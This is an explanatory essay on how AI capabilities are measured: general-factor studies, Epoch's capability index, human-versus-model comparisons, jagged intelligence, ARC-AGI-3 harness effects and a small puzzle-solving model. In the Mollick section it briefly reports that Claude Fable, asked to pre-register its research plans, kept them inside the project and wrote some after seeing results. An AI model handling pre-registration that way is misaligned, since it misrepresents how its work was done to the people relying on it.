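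Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for model size. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 difficult tasks, from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. According to Zhu's summary, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Adjusting the scores for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, and what remains is about as strong as the correlation psychologists find between people's test scores.

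Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for it lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This change is very uncertain, with an interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

The adjustment removes a trend that includes real progress, since newer models have better data and training methods, as Zhu points out. The adjusted figure therefore shouldn't be treated as the true strength of general ability. It shows only whether models of the same age differ in one way or in several, which someone choosing between current models needs to know. Measuring how far AI has come since 2020 also requires the trend.

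### The Epoch Capabilities Index and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI uses the common trend to compare models that never took the same tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combined 39 benchmarks in 2025. The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and links them with the logistic function that also links a reward model's scores to raters' choices:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

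The parameter *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 on the scale and GPT-5 is at 150. On an invented benchmark with *D* = 145 and *a* = 0.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's expected score would be 18% and GPT-5's would be 62%.

The index fits well. Epoch reports in *Benchmark correlations* that its median correlation with individual benchmarks is 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. High correlations are expected because the index is built from these benchmarks. Epoch also warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which can make two benchmarks look more closely correlated than they are among current models.

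Epoch's 2025 *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis on the same data, with missing scores estimated, to look for differences between models that the single scale misses. The first component explained about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. A second component was on the borderline of what random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long office tasks but relatively poor at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". The bottom five were all OpenAI models.

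Epoch describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want many skills. Scores would rise together even if learning one skill did nothing for the others. A general factor could therefore appear in another way without a general ability. This explanation has no close equivalent in people, because nobody designs a person to do well on a list of tests.

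Epoch sees Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and long tasks and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though they might buy such data even if skills carried over well from one area to another. A benchmark that measured something unusual for the models would be a better test, but it is hard for outsiders to identify one because they don't know what data models were trained on.

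### Whether people and models lie on the same line

All these studies compare models with other models. Even a perfect factor among models wouldn't show that people belong on the same scale, as these invented scores make clear:

| | Science questions | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 30 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 40 |
| Person 1 | 20 | 60 |
| Person 2 | 30 | 70 |
| Person 3 | 40 | 80 |

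The two tests have a correlation of 1 among the models and also among the people, so one factor accounts for all the variance within each group. But across all six, the correlation is −0.71. If you know a model's science score, you can work out its puzzle score exactly, but the same calculation for a person would give a puzzle score 80 points too low. Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance if a given score reflects the same underlying ability in both groups. You can't check for this in a study that includes only models.

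Under the ECI formula, a person or model with a higher C has a higher expected score on every benchmark. So if a person reliably outscores a model on one benchmark and the model reliably outscores the person on another, a single scale of this kind is wrong for that pair.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds nine groups of people to the index, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract picture puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. To keep a single scale, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

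They then put those benchmarks back and described each person or AI model by four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark weights the abilities differently, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The four-ability model predicted held-out scores much better than the single index. It placed the best AI models above every group of people on scientific knowledge but below human experts on abstract puzzles.

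The number four is less certain than the reversal. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and their first calculations gave a different set of abilities on each run. The runs agreed on the abilities only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs ranked the human groups differently from the other six.

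Haznitrama and colleagues compared which tests people and models find hard. They used picture puzzles, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning, each in easier and harder versions. People largely agreed about which versions were difficult, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between one person and another. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed a pattern similar to people's, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.79. For the other eight models, the correlation with people was near zero or negative, so these models often found the versions that were hard for people relatively easy. This is hard to reconcile with a single index, which gives each test the same difficulty for everyone. However, each test had at most 11 human participants. The two models that resembled people were also among the strongest, so the mismatch may shrink as models improve.

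Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that researchers don't need to find an underlying trait. They would measure a system's generality by its expected performance over a range of tasks, whatever produces that performance. This avoids treating a factor as a thing inside the model, but someone still has to decide how much each task counts, which brings back the problem of arbitrary weights.

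Another approach is to define the scales by what questions demand instead of by how test-takers differ. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) does this with 18 rubrics. *Scales++* (2025), which uses 16 of these scales, describes how GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on how much it requires abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. A question about the height of tomorrow's tide might need level 3 in natural science, level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 0 in understanding other minds. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

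Adding a hundred weak models to the sample could change the result of a factor analysis, but it wouldn't change any system's level on these scales. The scales are therefore better suited than factor analysis to comparing people with machines. They can't show how many dimensions there are, because the researchers chose the abilities in advance, and two of those abilities may rise and fall together. The ratings also come from a language model and may not match how demanding a task is for a person. Placing people on the scales also requires enough of them to answer the same questions as the models.

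## Where AI systems stand above and below people

Researchers can compare AI systems with people by giving the systems tests that psychologists designed for people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Definition of AGI* to measure how far language models were from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

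### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy into ten abilities worth 10 points each. They split each ability's points among its parts. Reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. An AI that matched the adult on every part would score 100%.

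| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

No model can score above the adult's level. GPT-5 gets the full 10 points for mathematics, and so would a model that solved open research problems. The table therefore shows where models fall short of people, but not how far they exceed people elsewhere.

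The scores of zero for storing memories come from questions such as what address the user mentioned earlier in the day, or how the draft novel they shared yesterday ended. These models stop learning when training ends, so they keep nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software saves it. Users often get around this by pasting everything relevant into a single long request. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. People use diaries in a similar way, but they also remember things they never wrote down.

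GPT-5 earned 4 of the 6 retrieval points for producing ideas and words fluently, but none of the 4 for avoiding made-up facts. GPT-5.5 had a similar weakness in April 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reported that GPT-5.5 set a record for accuracy on the company's test of factual knowledge but did worse than other leading models on hallucination (stating falsehoods as facts). A model can evidently have more factual knowledge than its rivals and still be worse at recognising the limits of that knowledge.

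Some of the scores depend on how the test was run. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a 0 for adapting to unstated rules, an ability their framework illustrates with a card-sorting test in which the player must infer the sorting rule after being told only whether each choice was right. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave GPT-5 a game of this kind, it completed six rules in every run of the easier version and sorted 83% of the cards correctly. A perfect score is impossible because players only learn that the rule has changed by making a mistake. Grok 4.1 Fast completed only one rule on average. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which may explain part of the difference between its two results, and their framework leaves the scoring to human judgment.

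The equal weights are also open to dispute. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system with 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories still gets 9 points for its speed, although it can't retain anything. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead in this way and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside it.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries to fix the total by using a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. GPT-5's working memory scores are 100% for text, 0% for sound, 25% for images and 50% for combinations of these. Their ordinary average is about 44%, but their geometric mean is only 1.9%. (It would be zero, but the calculation replaces the 0 with a tiny positive number.) If the score for sound rose to 10%, the ordinary average would rise to 46% and the geometric mean to 33%. The geometric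 mean therefore exposes a severe weakness, but it exaggerates small improvements in the weakest ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues' project website lists no scores for models after GPT-5, so these profiles are out of date. They are still useful for deciding where to look for gaps.

### How uneven people are

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes giving the same tests to AI systems and a sample of people, and comparing their results on ten faculties such as reasoning and attention. It illustrates the idea with three hypothetical systems. One is below the median person on at least one faculty, another is above the median on all ten, and the third is in the top 1% on all ten.

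Most people would resemble the first system. Psychologists find a correlation of about 0.5 between two cognitive tests. If every pair of the ten faculties had that correlation and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten. Falling below the median at something is therefore normal, but GPT-5's profile is unusual because the drops are so large, from full marks in mathematics to zero for storing memories.

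Andrej Karpathy coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this pattern. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, he wrote in 2024 that AI systems do some things extremely well by human standards but "fail catastrophically" at others, and that it isn't always obvious which is which. He contrasted this with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving skills are highly correlated and improve together as they grow up.

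Language models' scores on different tests correlate strongly, but those correlations come from comparing models only with one another. A new model can beat an old one at everything and still be far better than people at programming and far worse than them at remembering yesterday's conversation.

### Gaps in recent models

The Indian Express reports that a few months after AI systems' success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, software engineer Anuradha Weeraman told several leading chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away. He asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk, which would have left his car behind.

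By November 2026, the gaps were harder to describe. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch and reported the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He concluded that Fable had "almost" reached that level and called it "Jagged AGI", adding that the jaggedness was no longer about simple errors or hallucinations.

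In one test, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable built a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors in it. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", and the second was a childish game in which you had to ring bells. Fable also explained the rhythm and word choice of poems without drawing on what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

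Mollick also asked Fable for an original research paper. Fable chose to study what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. It found the data and estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the design was clever and, on a first read, better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to register its plans in advance, but it kept them inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

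These are one person's impressions, and no human experts did the same tasks for comparison. Mollick was unsure whether the first Auden website reflected a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste or a vague request. He also stopped a third test, in which Fable planned a business, before finding out whether it could run one.

### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to expose gaps between people and AI. The test consists of small games that people find easy. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Human testers solve essentially all the games, but when the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. Two newer models scored lower in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%.

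In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of the test and 99.9% on another. The difference is the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard harness removes the model's reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies compete on equal terms. The other harness let Astra keep its reasoning between moves.

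The 62.7% figure is the right one for tracking progress since March, but there is a case for using 99.9% to compare Astra with people, because a person playing a new game remembers what they have just tried. With its reasoning kept, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it used an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level. But this kind of memory lasts for a game, so it doesn't show that Astra can store what it learns for weeks, which is the ability GPT-5 lacked.

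### When a better score means a better ability

Astra's result shows that at least some language models can learn the rules of unfamiliar games. How much more it shows depends on what other ways a model could have earned the same score.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a new model has some ability, and that a model with the ability passes a test 95% of the time. If a model without it would pass only 10% of the time, a pass should raise your estimate to 90%. But if developers have been training on similar questions, a model without the ability might pass 80% of the time. A pass then raises your estimate only to 54%.

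The forum post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* presents an extreme version of this worry. It treats a set of reasoning failures as strong evidence that current methods won't lead to AGI. But it argues that later success on the same tasks would provide "zero evidence" to the contrary, because developers might read the post and fix those particular failures. Such success would be zero evidence only if a model without the general ability were just as likely to pass as a model with it. Success on new tasks that require the same reasoning should still count as evidence.

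Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes a cycle in which critics say that some easy problems need true intelligence, a bigger model solves them, and the critics find slightly harder ones. In January 2020, for example, the AI critic Gary Marcus published easy problems that GPT-2 failed. This history is a good reason to doubt claims that a task is beyond AI, but a weaker reason to think that a model that solves the task has the ability behind it, since each new list of failures shows that something was still missing.

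A narrow program can also do surprisingly well on a test of general reasoning. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles. They consider this comparable to the top three scores of 2025, although those came from a private set. They see the result as evidence that symbolic programs can reason flexibly. It is also a reason to treat a score on these puzzles as weak evidence of a system's other abilities.

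ARC Prize tested the spring models on games that are not fully public, which makes the games harder to memorise, but developers can still write similar games and train on them. The foundation says its games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world, and that Astra's score is not proof of AGI.

### A model that solves only hard puzzles

Large language models learn from so much text that their strange failures are hard to trace to a cause. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model whose data he controlled completely. It learned the 15-puzzle, in which you slide 15 numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid with one empty square.

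Bhatia invented a language with 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop meaning "solved". Each sentence begins with 16 tokens that describe the starting board. The rest lists the tiles to slide, in order, and ends with the full stop. He generated a million random boards, had a fixed algorithm solve them, and trained the model to predict the next token in the resulting sentences.

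The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards, nearly always with exactly the moves the algorithm would have made. It couldn't have memorised the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia next gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

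Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so there is roughly a 70% chance that the million training boards included none that easy. The model had learned to start from well-scrambled boards, and its accuracy dropped sharply on easier ones. People who learn the puzzle do worse on the well-scrambled boards.

Yet each of the million solutions included a board one move from the end, followed by the move that solved it. Such a board had almost certainly never appeared at the start of a sequence, however. The model's ability to make the last move depended on the long run of moves before it.

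Adding some easy boards to the training data would probably help, but that fix depends on Bhatia knowing what is missing. The developer of a commercial model has no complete list of the situations missing from its training data. But commercial models are trained on far more varied data, so the experiment shows how such a failure can arise, not how common it is.

### Whether cheap, exact feedback explains the pattern

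AI ability may also be uneven because developers can reward some skills with automatic checks but not others. If these checks drive progress, abilities should grow fastest where feedback is exact and easy to get.

Much of the evidence fits the idea that AI is strongest where a program can check the result. Mathematics and programming are the usual examples of AI's strengths, and GPT-5 scored 10 for mathematics, up from GPT-4's 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building software attacks, which either work or don't. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating workflows with several steps, according to Business Standard. The two tests may differ in difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive. The weaknesses that Mollick found also fit, because no program can check whether a course is joyless or which 100 pages to cut from a paper.

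But several abilities don't follow the rule:

- **Writing.** GPT-4 already had full marks for writing in 2023, and there is no exact check for a good paragraph. It had a vast amount of human writing to imitate.
- **Spatial puzzles.** A computer can generate endless mazes and rotated shapes and mark the answers perfectly, yet GPT-5 scored 0 for both visual reasoning and visual scanning. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested four language models on the 8-puzzle, a smaller relative of Bhatia's puzzle, without letting them run code. Even when another program supplied only valid moves, none of the models solved a single puzzle.
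- **Memory.** Checking whether a model remembers an address is about as cheap and exact as feedback gets. GPT-5 still scored 0, because it had no way to store the address.

An AI system's strengths also depend on what its developers choose to work on. ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* reports that the researchers behind the ten-ability framework attribute the weak scores for sound to company priorities, since startups such as Sesame AI were already ahead of the leading developers.

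Feedback that is easy to get therefore seems to speed up progress on a skill when the model's design allows it to learn that skill and a developer decides to train it. This version of the hypothesis is more plausible but harder to test, because anyone can explain away a lagging skill by saying that nobody tried to improve it. A fair test would be to spend the same amount on training two neglected skills, one easy to check and one hard, and compare the gains.

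Skills that are easy to mark are the ones developers can train and researchers can put in a benchmark, so benchmarks can give a distorted measure of AI's abilities. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, argue that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less likely it is to represent complex professional work. If so, benchmarks make AI look stronger than it is, because they leave out many of the tasks where it is weakest.

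### A different kind of mind, or a passing stage

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in June 2026, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI systems still fail in puzzling, unhumanlike ways even as they improve. She thinks this mix of strengths and weaknesses reveals a kind of cognition unlike ours. One of her examples is a school problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The kiwis' size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems included such irrelevant details.

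Mitchell concludes that if these systems have internal models of the world, those models are "not like ours". She traces the difference to how people learn. People are curious, have bodies, act on the world to see what happens and care about the results, while a language model starts by predicting text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also stressed the difference by calling his essay on GPT-6 Astra "An Alien Mind", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

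Bhatia's puzzle supports part of Mitchell's view, because his model played almost perfectly without learning the puzzle as a person would. But it also offers a simpler explanation for strange errors than the lack of a body or curiosity, because training on a million boards with no easy ones was enough to cause such errors.

Others expect the unevenness to disappear. In Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), Hassabis says that developers must fix jagged intelligence before they reach AGI, which he expected in five to eight years. He also wants models to keep learning after release, instead of being "kind of frozen". Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, was more optimistic. ZDNet Korea reports that he estimated a 50% chance that some model will score at least 95% on their framework by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by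 the end of 2030. His team thought only continual learning needed a research breakthrough, and ordinary research and engineering could close the other gaps.

Todd, who expects progress, argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that some of the remaining gaps look like gaps in raw skill rather than a lack of tools and software around existing models.

If Mitchell is right, fixing one failure should do little to prevent others, and researchers should keep finding simple tasks that defeat the best models. Rewording a problem or adding an irrelevant detail should still cause errors, and a model's score on a test designed for people should remain a poor guide to how well it will do at work. If the unevenness is instead a passing stage, tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI should become rare. Models should also do better on new tests before developers have trained them for those tests.

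Both sides have some evidence so far. In spring 2026, models that excelled at mathematics and code scored below 1% on games that people find easy, as Mitchell's view would predict. Six months later the best score was 62.7%, and Mollick was complaining about an overlong paper and a dull website, which are faults that people have too. The first scores on the next test of this kind will be more informative than another rise on ARC-AGI-3. If a model as strong as Astra starts near zero on new games that any adult can solve, Mitchell's explanation will be much more plausible. If it starts close to the human score, there will be a stronger case that such weaknesses are a passing stage, at least in learning the rules of games.
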